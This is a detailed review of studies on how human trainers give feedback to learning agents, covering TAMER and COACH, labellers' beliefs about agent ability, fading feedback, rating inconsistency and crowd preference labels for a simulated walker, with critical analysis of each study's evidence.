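TAMER learns to predict a trainer's signals. According to the survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), it in effect treats each signal as a rating against a fixed ideal policy.

MacGlashan and colleagues used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, to show what can go wrong. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. First they showed it the ball alone and, when it stayed still, rewarded it with many rapid presses, which added up to a large signal. Then they showed it the cylinder alone and trained it to drive forward. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it with a single press, it drove forward.

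To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose TAMER predicts a signal of 4 for staying and 3 for driving forward, so the robot stays. The trainer presses once, which gives a signal of 1. Because this is below the predicted 4, TAMER lowers its prediction for staying, say halfway, to 2.5. Driving forward now has the higher prediction. Under COACH, by contrast, any positive signal makes staying more likely.

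Giving recent signals more weight, as Knox and Stone did, can make this failure worse. As praise fades, the prediction falls for the action the robot keeps taking but stays at the old, higher level for the action it has stopped taking. This weighting would help only if the trainer also rated the other actions again by the new standard.

The same forgetting appeared in ordinary training. The trainer, a co-author, taught the robot five behaviours with COACH, each in less than two minutes. With TAMER, the robot learned three of them but failed at the two that combined simpler skills. One of these required it to go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, and training on the cylinder made it forget part of what it had learned about the ball. The comparison is qualitative, and the trainer deliberately gave less praise for behaviour the robot had already adopted, which suits COACH. The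 comparison therefore shows that the failure can happen, but not how often it would happen with an ordinary user.

MacGlashan and colleagues simulated an agent learning to cross an eight-by-five grid to a goal without touching a row of forbidden squares. The feedback was computed by a program rather than given by a person, and they ran each combination of learner and feedback 99 times. When the feedback equalled the advantage, COACH learned best. TAMER did very badly at first, and in 29 per cent of runs it had still not improved after 100 attempts at the task. When the feedback rewarded every correct step by a fixed standard, both learned well and TAMER was slightly better. In this simulation, the usefulness of the feedback depended on whether it matched the learning algorithm's assumption about how it was generated.

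### When a changed label is correct

The trainer in the example praises the medium turn early in training and punishes it late. A learner that assumes a fixed standard must treat one of these labels as a mistake. Advise, a method that *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes, treats each signal as a judgment of whether the action was right and assumes that the trainer is correct with some fixed probability. Ten early signals of praise and ten late ones of punishment would cancel out, leaving Advise with no evidence either way. A learner that assumes a moving standard can treat all twenty as correct.

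A trainer who follows one rule throughout can therefore score badly on self-consistency. Measured label accuracy can also be misleading. If the reference label is "good" only for the best action, early praise for the medium turn counts as an error and later punishment of it counts as correct, so the trainer seems to become more accurate as the agent improves. Raters may also agree less if some joined late and never saw the early behaviour.

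Preference comparisons should be less sensitive to how the robot usually behaves. The medium and slow turns start from the same state, so a person who judges them by advantage subtracts the same state value, V, from each. The slow turn's advantage is therefore 5 higher whether the robot usually turns fast, slow or at random.

That argument assumes that Q values stay fixed, as in the example. In general, Q also depends on what the agent will do after the action. A shortcut along a cliff is the better route for a car that never slips, but not for one that often does. A person's preference may therefore change when the agent's abilities change, or when the person's beliefs about those abilities change.

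### What labellers believe the agent can do

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* reports an experiment on such beliefs, using a simulated self-driving car. The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. One group watched a video of the car obeying traffic laws and safely overtaking a slower car, another watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and the third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with one clip of faster driving and one of more cautious driving. All the driving in these clips was legal.

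People who had seen the crashes leaned more towards the cautious clips than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). Ignoring ties, this means that if each person who saw the crashes is compared with each person who saw the safe drive, the one who saw the crashes was more cautious in about 65 per cent of the pairs. The group without a video did not differ reliably from either of the others, so it is unclear whether the crashes made people more cautious, the safe drive made them bolder, or both.

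The result also comes from a heavily filtered sample. The researchers recruited 259 people and kept the 146 who passed two attention checks with extreme confidence. They then dropped eight at random to make the groups equal, with 46 in each, and used only answers given with extremely high confidence. They argue that low confidence on such platforms often reflects inattention. But a video might influence unsure people more or less than confident ones, so the effect may differ in size in an ordinary pool of labellers.

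Like the dog experiment, this one shows that what people have seen an agent do can change how they judge identical behaviour. It extends the finding to preference comparisons, though the effect was much smaller. A crash video is a crude stand-in for the start of training. The crashes may simply have reminded people that driving is dangerous, although people who saw them also wrote less favourably about the car's skills when asked what it still needed to learn.

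The researchers also worked out how much a wrong belief can cost. Let δ be the error in the labeller's estimate of how valuable an action is, compared with an accurate belief about the agent. If the wrong belief affects one action in one state, then

(reward with the wrong belief) ≥ (reward with an accurate belief) − δ / (1 − γ)

where γ, the discount factor, is the weight of the next step's reward relative to this one's. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 can cost up to 10 in total reward, and with γ = 0.99 up to 100. The proof assumes that labellers make no random errors, that each clip lasts a single step, and that the trained policy respects every preference.

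The bound describes the worst case, in which the agent spends all its time in the state that the labeller has misjudged. A tighter version multiplies the error by the share of time that the trained agent spends in that state, with later steps counting less. If that share is 5 per cent, the loss at γ = 0.9 is at most 0.5. Wrong beliefs about states that the final policy rarely visits therefore cause little loss.

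To see the effect on usefulness, the researchers trained an agent on synthetic preferences in a small grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The agent acted at random some fraction of the time, and the synthetic labeller assumed a value for that fraction, which could be right or wrong. The table gives the average reward after training.

| Labeller assumes | Agent never random | Agent 10% random | Agent 30% random | Agent 50% random |
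|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never random | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% random | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% random | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% random | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The labeller's correct assumption about the agent gave the best result in three of the four columns. In the fourth, the agent acted at random 10 per cent of the time and did better when the labeller assumed it was perfect. Correct assumptions helped the clumsiest agents modestly. The largest losses occurred when the labeller underestimated an agent that could act perfectly.

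The researchers therefore advise developers to keep showing labellers the current policy during training. The final policy is best when labellers have an accurate belief about what the agent will be able to do after training. The current policy is a good guide to this late in training but a poor one during early exploration, because an agent that acts at random now may drive well in the end. People who see only the random behaviour might favour the long way round the cliff for an agent that will soon be able to take the short one. The researchers also suggest telling labellers about the agent's known limits and projected strengths, which may be more useful early in training.

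With COACH, by contrast, judging behaviour relative to the current policy is right in every phase, because the algorithm uses each signal to update the policy that produced the behaviour. Judging this way is riskier for a system that keeps early preferences and trains on them until the end.

### Seeing improvement that did not happen

Both kinds of feedback depend on people noticing how the agent has changed. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) points out that researchers have studied how agents learn from feedback much more than whether users can tell that their feedback improved a policy.

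In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan ran three experiments in which people reviewed the output of a system whose accuracy stayed at exactly 80 per cent. Participants estimated its accuracy after each of three rounds.

In two of the experiments, the system decided whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook, and showed the five words that most influenced its decision. Among 144 crowd workers, the estimates rose in every round. Everyone saw the passages in the same order, so the later ones might have made the system look better. Honeycutt and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 94 participants from a university computing department and varied the order. The estimates were again higher in the third round than in the first, but the effect was much weaker,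 which suggests that the order or the different participants accounted for part of the original rise.

In the remaining experiment, 107 people checked whether a system had found the human faces in photographs, and their estimates of its accuracy fell over the rounds. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember a missed face because it is an obvious mistake, while the choice of important words is partly a matter of opinion, so people may gradually accept the system's reasoning. They did not test this explanation directly, and the tasks also differed in other ways.

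In the face experiment, telling people that the system was learning from them made no detectable difference to their estimates. In the text experiments, even people who gave no feedback and had no reason to expect an update saw an improvement.

Honeycutt and colleagues kept only participants who correctly judged at least 75 per cent of the system's right answers and at least 75 per cent of its mistakes. People can therefore label individual outputs accurately and still be wrong about whether the system is getting better.

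If trainers make the same mistake about an agent, they will judge it against the wrong baseline. Suppose the robot still turns at random, so V is 5, but the trainer thinks it has improved and puts V at 7. A slow turn now earns +3 instead of +5, and a medium turn earns −2 instead of 0. COACH can tolerate this on average, because subtracting the same amount from the feedback for every action in a state leaves the expected adjustment unchanged. TAMER can tolerate it only if the trainer rates all three turns again by the new standard. If the trainer rates only the slow turn again, TAMER's prediction for that turn falls while the other two stay the same, so the trainer's mistake could make the robot unlearn its best turn.

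## What trainers do during live teaching sessions

When a person teaches an agent that is actually learning, the feedback and the agent's behaviour affect each other. Experimenters cannot control the behaviour, as they did with the virtual dog, so it is harder to tell why a trainer's feedback has changed. But live sessions do show how much feedback trainers choose to give, how much of it is praise, and whether they rate the same behaviour consistently.

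### Fading feedback in a chat room

The observation that trainers give less feedback over time goes back at least to work on Cobot, a program that took part in the text-based online community LambdaMOO. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes how Cobot learned from users' rewards and punishments.

Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two users or staying silent. Users could reward or punish it by typing a command. Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and acted on a mixture of the policies for the users in the room.

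Over five months, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and users rewarded or punished 3,171 of them, about 5 per cent. Of the 254 users who gave any feedback, 218 responded to 20 actions or fewer and only 15 responded to 50 or more.

The average reward per action fell over the five months. So did the total amount of feedback, counting praise and punishment alike, so users were not simply replacing praise with punishment. Two of the most active trainers, whose tastes Cobot had learned, also gave feedback less and less often. One of them liked "roll calls", a word game in which users take turns agreeing with a phrase, and Cobot's policy for her chose roll calls 99 per cent of the time. The other preferred remarks about the mood of the room, which Cobot's policy for that user chose 38 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for a random policy.

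The researchers concluded that satisfied users see no need to keep rewarding correct behaviour or to punish an occasional mistake. They also thought users' tastes changed over time, because a feature that delights people when new can irritate them later.

These records don't show whether users were satisfied or bored. Cobot learned its policies from the users' rewards, so the match between the two doesn't show that users were still pleased some months later. The result also covers only how often users gave feedback. Nobody could measure the accuracy of that feedback because there was no reference answer for whether a roll call deserved a reward.

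### More feedback as training went on

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal also expected feedback to decline as trainers got used to the task. They asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated kitchen robot, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven.

The trainers taught Sophie by sending her rewards between −1 and 1, which they set by dragging the mouse up or down. They could click on an object to make the reward about that object, but they could not give instructions or demonstrate anything. They trained for as long as they thought necessary and earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the task Sophie could then do alone. All but one succeeded. A software error interrupted four sessions, so some of the results cover only 13 people.

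Trainers gave 0.77 rewards per action on average. The ratio rose over the first three quarters of the session, by which time many trainers were giving about one reward per action. In interviews, trainers said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping, even though Sophie did not react to it immediately.

This took the trainers a while because of how Sophie learned. She used Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of each action in each state. Her behaviour looked fairly random until a failure restarted the task, and then she seemed to improve all at once.

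The rise does not necessarily contradict what happened with Cobot, because trainers in the kitchen could end the session once they were satisfied, while satisfied LambdaMOO users could stay in the room and fall silent. The figures also leave out the last quarter of training, when a decline would be most likely.

About 70 per cent of the rewards were positive. Most trainers already gave more praise than punishment in the first quarter, well before Sophie behaved correctly, which contradicted Thomaz and colleagues' initial assumption that the praise reflected her improvement. A trainer's early praise is therefore a poor guide to how well the agent is doing. Some trainers said they believed Sophie would learn better from praise, and others may have stopped punishing her because she seemed to ignore it.

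Many trainers also used rewards to suggest what Sophie should do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it was still empty on the shelf, before there was anything to praise. Q-learning cannot use such a hint because it applies the reward to the last action. If Sophie has just put down the spoon and the trainer sends a reward that means "now take the bowl", the algorithm counts it as a reward for putting down the spoon. The trainer's suggestion may be right and still give the algorithm wrong feedback about that action.

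Many trainers tried these object messages in the first quarter but had mostly stopped by the last, because the messages did not seem to work. This may have removed some wrong labels. Trainers stopped because of what they had learned about Sophie, regardless of how much she had learned. They may still have given hints through ordinary rewards, which look the same in the records as feedback on the last action.

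Help from the system can speed up this kind of learning. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025) reports a study of 150 people who showed a virtual robot combinations of tokens to teach it to solve a puzzle. The teachers also wrote down what they wanted the robot to learn from each combination, and a language model matched their words to a list of concepts. The mismatch score for a round is the share of the concepts the robot learned that the teacher had not intended, or 1 if the robot learned nothing.

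Teachers given feedback based on this score taught better than those given feedback on the robot's performance or no feedback at all. They were teaching by example, so the result may not apply to teaching with rewards and punishments. It supports the idea that people teach badly partly because they misunderstand the learner, and that they can correct the misunderstanding while they teach.

### Teaching and critiquing

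If trainers taper their feedback as a teaching strategy, they should do it only when they believe they are teaching. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues tested how this belief affected students at the University of Texas. The students gave feedback to a TAMER agent playing Tetris, in which a player stacks falling pieces to fill and clear rows. While each piece fell, they could reward or punish the placement of the previous one on a scale from −4 to 4.

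The researchers told 27 students that the agent was learning from their feedback. They told 30 others to critique a recording of an agent learning. Their main prediction was that the teachers would give much less feedback once the agent played reasonably well, and that the agent might perform worse as a result.

Feedback frequency and the agents' final performance were similar in the two groups. Knox and colleagues measured how strongly the data supported "no difference" using Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The factor in favour of no difference was 4.28 for performance and 4.67 for frequency. If both hypotheses were equally likely at the start, the probability of no difference is now about 81 per cent for performance and 82 per cent for frequency.

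There was also no sign that feedback frequency changed differently over the session for teachers and critics. This is some evidence against deliberate tapering, but the students had little room for a strategy. They were told to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move, and they responded to a large share of the moves.

As in the kitchen study, trainers in every group gave more praise than punishment. The same was true of every group in a follow-up experiment, in which the researchers told students to reward or punish the agent only if they felt it was necessary.

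### Agents that played badly on purpose

In the follow-up, some agents played worse when their trainers were silent. Knox and colleagues expected this to attract more feedback, much as a misbehaving child attracts attention, and the extra feedback to produce better players.

These agents kept a running estimate of how often the trainer had recently responded, weighting each step five times as heavily as the one before it. If a trainer who had responded to every piece skipped one, the estimate fell from 1 to 0.2. The agent then became more likely to choose a placement it rated as mediocre or even the worst available.

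Thirty students trained agents of this kind. Another 30 trained agents whose misbehavior was determined by the feedback record of a student in the first group, regardless of what their own trainer did. The remaining 19 trained ordinary "greedy" agents, which always chose the placement with the highest predicted feedback.

The greedy agents learned to play better than the agents that reacted to silence (p = 0.015) and those that followed another student's record (p = 0.024). The deliberate mistakes did not lower the scores directly, because the researchers saved a copy of each agent at regular intervals and scored it on 20 games in which it used only the placements it rated best.

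The evidence that misbehaviour attracted more feedback is weak. Across all 79 students, feedback frequency did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers then looked only at students whose agents regularly cleared more than ten lines, because a deliberate mistake does not stand out if the agent always plays badly. Among these 36, those whose agents reacted to silence gave slightly more feedback than those with greedy agents, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

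This experiment is relevant to early exploration because the misbehaving agents kept showing their trainers poor actions. Feedback on these agents was less useful, and Knox and colleagues suggest two reasons.

One possible explanation is that the samples from the misbehaving agent were less useful. They help the agent tell mediocre placements from terrible ones, which matters less for finding the best placement than telling the top few apart, as feedback on a greedy agent helps it do. Feedback on misbehavior could even do harm, because the agent predicted feedback with a weighted sum of 46 features of the board. A formula this simple can't fit every placement well, so fitting the bad ones more closely may mean fitting the good ones less closely.

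The other possibility is that the trainers gave worse feedback, perhaps because the agent frustrated them.

Knox and colleagues suggested but did not run a test that would separate these explanations. A researcher would keep every board and placement that received feedback, replace the students' labels with those from one fixed scoring rule, and retrain the agents. If the greedy agents still played better, the difference in samples would be enough to explain the result. If the gap disappeared, the students' labels would be the more likely cause, and if it only shrank, both might have contributed. Hu and colleagues found that agents learn better from questions about their recent behaviour, which makes the first explanation plausible but does not rule out frustration.

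Results from the end of a session also need careful interpretation, because many agents never became competent. In one of the last rounds of tests, 23 of the 79 agents cleared at most one line per game, while 47 cleared more than 100. An average over all trainers late in the session therefore mixes feedback on skilled play with feedback on agents that still played poorly.

### Displays that keep trainers going

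Agents can also attract feedback without playing badly. In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues put a Tetris agent online and let people train it as often as they liked for seven days. They randomly assigned participants to three groups and analysed data from 51 of them. One group saw only the game, another also saw a bar chart of the lines cleared in each game, and the third saw a bar chart of the agent's uncertainty.

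The uncertainty bar showed how much the current board differed from the three most similar boards on which the trainer had already given feedback. Even wrong feedback would therefore lower the bar.

| Display | People | Extra training time | Extra feedback | Final lines per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | – | – | 926.5 |
| Performance | 16 | 2.2 times more | 1.7 times more | 1,241.8 |
| Uncertainty | 19 | 1.3 times more | 3.9 times more | 645.1 |

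The performance display and the uncertainty display both increased training time and the amount of feedback (one-sided p ≤ 0.05). The differences in the agents' final skill could be due to chance (p = 0.27 for the performance display and 0.24 for the uncertainty display).

Trainers gave less feedback over time, but the decline was much slower among those who saw the uncertainty bar. Part of the decline came from people who stopped training altogether. By 2,800 placements, everyone without a display had stopped. The agents had made nearly all their progress in the first 600 placements, so much of the later feedback went to agents that were no longer improving.

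Li and colleagues ran a simulation to find out why so much feedback might have produced worse players. They took the records of trainers who had seen no display, added random praise or punishment to a quarter of the placements that had received no feedback, and trained new agents on the result. These agents' final skill was close to that of the agents in the uncertainty group. After the first 400 placements, however, the uncertainty bar in the real group was so low that adding random feedback to half of the placements without feedback gave the best match.

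Li and colleagues take this to mean that trainers became more distracted once the agent stopped improving, and gave nearly random feedback just to lower the bar. If so, feedback can stay frequent late in training even as it becomes less accurate. But the evidence is indirect. Careful feedback on a wider range of boards would also have lowered the bar, and the gap in skill that the simulation reproduces was not significant.

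Competition had a much smaller effect in a larger study. In *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward*, Li, Hung and Whiteson (2015) had 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam (209 adults and 352 children) train an agent to play a version of Super Mario. All of them could see how well their agent was playing. Some also saw the scores and ranks of the others in their group, usually family or friends.

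Visitors who saw the ranking gave slightly more feedback (p = 0.05, r = 0.10). In a second comparison, in which the researchers had also told visitors to use facial expressions to train the agent, the difference was smaller and not significant (p = 0.15, r = 0.06). The ranking made no significant difference to the agents' final performance. Competition may therefore increase feedback a little, but the feedback counts are totals for whole sessions, so we can't tell from them whether it prevents tapering.

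### Different ratings for the same behaviour

To measure self-consistency, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, showed 90 crowd workers 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. The second 100 clips were identical to the first 100, but the researchers did not tell the workers this. Half of the workers rated each clip as good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10.

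The workers who chose between good and bad gave the same answer both times for 76.3 per cent of clips. Those who gave scores repeated the exact score for only 25.2 per cent of clips, but their two scores were within two points for 77.7 per cent. Yu and colleagues conclude that scores are about as consistent as good-or-bad ratings if small differences don't count.

A guesser will also match by luck more often when the rule for a match is looser. The table below corrects for this as kappa does, on the simplifying assumption that a guesser uses every answer equally often.

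| Rating | Same both times | Expected from guessing | Agreement above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50.0% | 0.53 |
| Score, exact match | 25.2% | 9.1% | 0.18 |
| Score, within 1 point | 58.2% | 25.6% | 0.44 |
| Score, within 2 points | 77.7% | 40.5% | 0.63 |

The correction does not change the conclusion that people contradicted themselves fairly often within half an hour, even on a task as simple as pressing a button.

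For 74 of the 90 workers, the average rating moved up or down between the two halves by more than half a point on the scale or by more than five percentage points in the share of "good" ratings. The threshold is low enough that random changes can exceed it. If 24 of a worker's 100 good-or-bad ratings flip at random, the share of "good" ratings will move by more than five points about three times in ten. A stricter statistical test still found a change in 15 of the 45 workers who chose between good and bad and in 27 of the 45 who gave scores.

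Among the 74 workers, 48 became more generous and 26 became harsher. If people raised their standards simply because time had passed, most would be expected to become harsher. The robot's skill was the same in both halves, so the result shows that ratings can drift even when behaviour stays the same. It is still compatible with standards rising when an agent improves. Practice, fatigue and boredom could each have contributed, but the study's design cannot separate their effects.

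Inconsistent scores can still be useful for training. Yu and colleagues wrote a filter that sorts each person's scores into a positive and a negative group and adjusts the scores' strength to fit that person's habits. Robots trained on the filtered scores earned 4.22 more reward on average than robots trained on good-or-bad ratings, on a scale from −50 to 14, but the unfiltered scores gave no such advantage.

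In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) looked for inconsistency in live training. They used recordings of 50 people who had guided agents in three video games with continuous ratings between −1 and 1. Training lasted five minutes in one game and ten in each of the others. They hypothesized that people praise an agent for exploring at first but later expect it to pursue the goal.

For the closest comparison, they picked eight short stretches of play from each game in one person's sessions and paired each stretch with the most similar one at least 100 time steps away. The paired stretches looked almost identical but received very different ratings.

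This shows low self-consistency, but it doesn't establish that standards rose. If they had, the later rating in each pair would tend to be lower, and Ji and Chen give evidence only about the size of the differences, not their direction. A person whose attention wandered would also rate similar stretches differently. Because the agents were learning throughout, even a clear trend could have come from their growing skill or the passage of time.

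Ji and Chen's training method provides better evidence of drift. It converts the ratings into preference comparisons, but only between stretches of behavior that a person rated within the same five seconds. When they removed this limit for the 15 people who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests, the agents did worse. If the ratings contained only random errors, two ratings from opposite ends of a session would be as comparable as two from the same five seconds. The result therefore suggests that people's standards changed during the session, although the limit also changes which situations the method compares.

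### Why trainers fall silent

Trainers who taper their feedback may be satisfied, tired or bored, or they may be holding back on purpose.

Fatigue alone does not explain the evidence. Tired trainers should respond less whatever the agent does, but Sophie's trainers responded more as the session went on. In the online Tetris study, trainers who saw a bar chart kept training for longer, though the chart would not have made them less tired. Those trainers could also take breaks over seven days, so fatigue may matter more in a single long session.

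Boredom is harder to rule out, because a bar chart or a family ranking gives people something new to watch. Bored and satisfied trainers also look the same, since both stop giving feedback when the agent repeats the same good behaviour. They should differ when the agent gets worse, because satisfied trainers then have a reason to respond again.

The closest test of whether trainers give less feedback because they are satisfied or because they are bored came from Tetris agents that misbehaved. Successful trainers gave these agents slightly more feedback, which fits the satisfaction explanation. But the increase was only marginally significant, and an agent that makes surprising mistakes may also be less boring to watch.

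Untrained people show little sign of deliberately tapering their feedback. Students who thought they were teaching gave about as much feedback as those who thought they were critiquing a recording. Sophie's trainers changed their strategy as they came to understand her, but they gave more feedback. The clearest case of deliberate tapering comes from the study by MacGlashan and colleagues, in which one of the researchers trained the robot.

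However, trainers may reduce their feedback without planning to. If they judge each action against the agent's usual behaviour, as the advantage model assumes, their feedback will diminish as the agent improves.

How an agent should interpret silence depends on why the trainer has stopped giving feedback. If trainers stop because they are satisfied, the agent could treat silence as mild praise and so avoid unlearning good behaviour. But if they are bored or have given up, the same rule would reinforce whatever the agent was doing when they stopped paying attention.

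## Crowd labels collected at ten points in an agent's training

When a live trainer stops giving feedback, nobody can tell how they would have judged the agent's later behaviour. Preference comparisons avoid this problem because the experimenter decides when to ask questions and how many to ask. Metcalf and colleagues at Apple used them to collect the same number of labels in each of ten rounds, from when the agent's behaviour was mostly unstructured to when it was close to the target.

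Metcalf and colleagues measured agreement, label accuracy and usefulness, and the three did not change in the same way. They conclude in one place that labelling gets harder as the agent improves, and in another that it gets easier.

### How the study worked

The agent controlled the "walker", a simulated two-legged figure from a standard collection of test tasks. In separate experiments it learned to stand, to walk and to run. It acted at random for the first 1,000 steps and spent the next 9,000 exploring without feedback on the task. Labelling took place at step 10,000 and then every 20,000 steps, with the last round at step 190,000. Training then continued to step 500,000 without new labels.

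In each round, the program drew pairs of clips at random from stored behaviour and kept the 200 on which several reward models disagreed most. Fifty people judged each pair. They read a description of the task, watched the two clips side by side, and answered that the first was better, the second was better, both were equally good, or they could not tell. The majority answer became the label. Metcalf and colleagues discarded the pairs for which the majority could not tell (at most 27 in a round) and trained the reward model on 100 of the remaining pairs, chosen at random. They repeated this random choice ten times to see how much it mattered.

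A second set of agents learned from a synthetic labeller that always preferred the clip with the higher total reward. A third set learned directly from the hand-written reward function and served as the yardstick. The usefulness of the labels is given as a normalised return:

normalised return = average over training steps of (reward of the agent trained on labels / reward of the agent trained on the reward function)

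An agent with a normalised return of 1 did as well as one that was given the reward function. Both agents are learning, so an agent can score close to 1 early in training while still being bad at the task.

The 2,033 participants lived in 46 countries and gave an average of 138 judgements each, or about 280,000 in total. Nobody judged the same pair twice, so the study cannot measure self-consistency. Participants could stop whenever they liked, so those in later rounds may have been a different mix of people or more practised.

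### The first round

No agent had received feedback before the first round, so all the agents had behaved identically and the same 200 pairs could be used for both labellers and all three tasks. People judged each pair for standing, for walking and for running. The agents then trained for 20,000 steps on the resulting reward models.

| Task | Normalised return, human labels | Normalised return, synthetic labels | Crowd labels that match synthetic ones |
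|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 71% |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 75% |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 58% |

Human labels were more useful in all three tasks, but the evidence is weaker for running. The difference there is 0.05, and Metcalf and colleagues describe a 0.07 difference on the same task as within one standard deviation. They report no measure of spread for the other two tasks in this comparison.

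The scores for running are probably high because the agent used for comparison had made little progress by step 30,000. Agents take longer to learn to run than to stand, even with the reward function. Hu and colleagues found that, in some tasks with a four-legged robot, agents trained on a scripted labeller's preferences could also overtake agents trained on the reward function early in training, so the score of 1.01 isn't evidence of something special about human labels.

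The lead was also short-lived. Averaged over the first 190,000 steps, normalised returns for human and synthetic labels differed by at most 0.02 in any task. Only the first round therefore supports the claim that human labels are better early in training.

Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people have a larger advantage in easier tasks because the behaviour is easier to judge. But they describe standing as the easiest task, and the largest difference was in walking. Three tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

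The match rates in the last column are the label accuracy of the majority vote, measured against the synthetic labels. They understate how often people agreed with the synthetic labeller when they made a choice, because it never declared a tie in this round, so every human tie counts as a mismatch. For example, if the crowd had declared a tie on 20 per cent of the standing pairs, it would have matched the synthetic labels on 89 per cent of the rest.

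### How a tie can help

Metcalf and colleagues also use ties to explain the crowd's early success. The synthetic labeller declares a tie only if two clips have exactly the same total reward, which almost never happens. The crowd declared a tie on some pairs, and its votes on most of the others were far from unanimous. Metcalf and colleagues scored the vote on each pair from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous choice. Most pairs in the first round scored below 0.4, which is about the score for a 40–10 split.

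The effect of a tie follows from the way the reward model learns. Let p be the model's probability that the left clip is better, and let y be the label: 1 for left, 0 for right and 0.5 for a tie. Training reduces the loss

−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

Each label changes the gap between the clips' scores in proportion to y − p. Suppose the model predicts a preference for the left clip with p = 0.9, although both clips are equally bad. A tie gives 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, which narrows the gap, while a label of "left" gives 1 − 0.9 = +0.1, which widens it.

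In the cup-carrying example, suppose two robots bump around beside the sink. The left one ends up with a few more drops of water and happens to be facing the window. A synthetic labeller prefers the left clip, and the label is the same as if that robot had delivered a full cup. The reward model may then learn to reward facing the window. A tie label would train the reward model to score the two clips equally, so it would be less likely to learn this irrelevant pattern.

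The tying teacher did well on Lee and colleagues' four-legged walking task, which supports this explanation, but it remains untested for the crowd. People may also have noticed something that the total reward misses, such as a posture from which the figure could soon stand up. A synthetic labeller that declares a tie on close pairs would help separate these explanations. If it did as well as the crowd on the same 200 pairs, ties would probably be enough to explain the difference. Metcalf and colleagues tested only the labeller that always picks a winner.

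Their method also discards the size of the majority. If 30 people prefer the left clip and 20 the right, the label is the same as if all 50 had preferred the left. Training the reward model on the vote share instead (y = 0.6 in this example) would preserve the weak preferences that Metcalf and colleagues think were helpful.

### The gap after the last labels

Human and synthetic labels were about equally useful up to the last round. After that, the agents trained on human labels fell behind.

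| Training steps | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–190,000 | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 0–190,000 | Synthetic | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 190,000–500,000 | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 190,000–500,000 | Synthetic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The late averages have a reported spread of 0.03 to 0.05. The differences for standing (0.35) and walking (0.11) are well above that, while the difference for running (0.07) is less clear. The agents trained on human labels improved on this measure in all three tasks, although Metcalf and colleagues call the result a drop in performance. These agents improved less than the others, and hardly at all in standing.

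Metcalf and colleagues conclude that the crowd could not guide the agent as well once its behaviour resembled the target. The evidence is indirect, because the gap appeared after people had stopped labelling. From step 190,000 onwards, the agent trained on a reward model fitted to labels from all ten rounds, and it may have behaved in ways that nobody had judged. A fault in the reward model could come from labels in the second round as easily as from the tenth, and could do little harm until the agent had trained long enough to exploit it.

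An agent's learning can slow when labelling ends, even if the labels are perfect. Hu and colleagues found that some of their agents stopped improving when a scripted labeller stopped providing labels. This cannot fully explain the gap, because the synthetic labels in the crowd study also stopped at step 190,000 and the agents trained on them still reached 0.96 in standing. After that point, the reward models trained on human labels must have matched the hand-written reward less closely than those trained on synthetic labels.

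That might be because of the clips rather than the labels, since people and the synthetic labeller judged different behaviour after the first round. Metcalf and colleagues could separate the two causes by training new agents on the synthetic labels they already computed for every pair the crowd judged. These agents would still fall behind if the choice of clips was the cause, and would catch up if the human labels were.

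The score may also be part of the problem. For walking and running, the hand-written reward function favours an upright torso and forward speed, with no separate term for a natural gait. People who preferred a more natural but slower gait would therefore lower the agent's score even if their labels matched what they wanted. But the crowd's labels did not reliably produce a walk. In the example that Metcalf and colleagues show, an agent trained on human labels to walk is running, because both its feet leave the ground.

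### Whether labelling became harder or easier

Metcalf and colleagues list among their main findings that labelling becomes challenging for people as the agent approaches the target behaviour. But later in the article, they suggest that it becomes easier, because more pairs contain one clip that is clearly better.

The rise in agreement supports the second interpretation. Kappa rose from about 0.1 to 0.45 because people chose the same clip more often, not because more of them declared a tie. Practice could also have contributed.

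The late gap supports the first interpretation, as do the ties and match rates in some of the tasks. The task with the largest late gap does not show the clearest signs of difficulty in the last rounds, as it should if labelling had become harder near the target.

| Task | Late gap in normalised return | Ties in the later rounds | Match rate in the last two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.35 | Fall | Rises slightly |
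| Walk | 0.11 | Rise after step 110,000 | Falls |
| Run | 0.07 | Rise after step 110,000 | Rises slightly |

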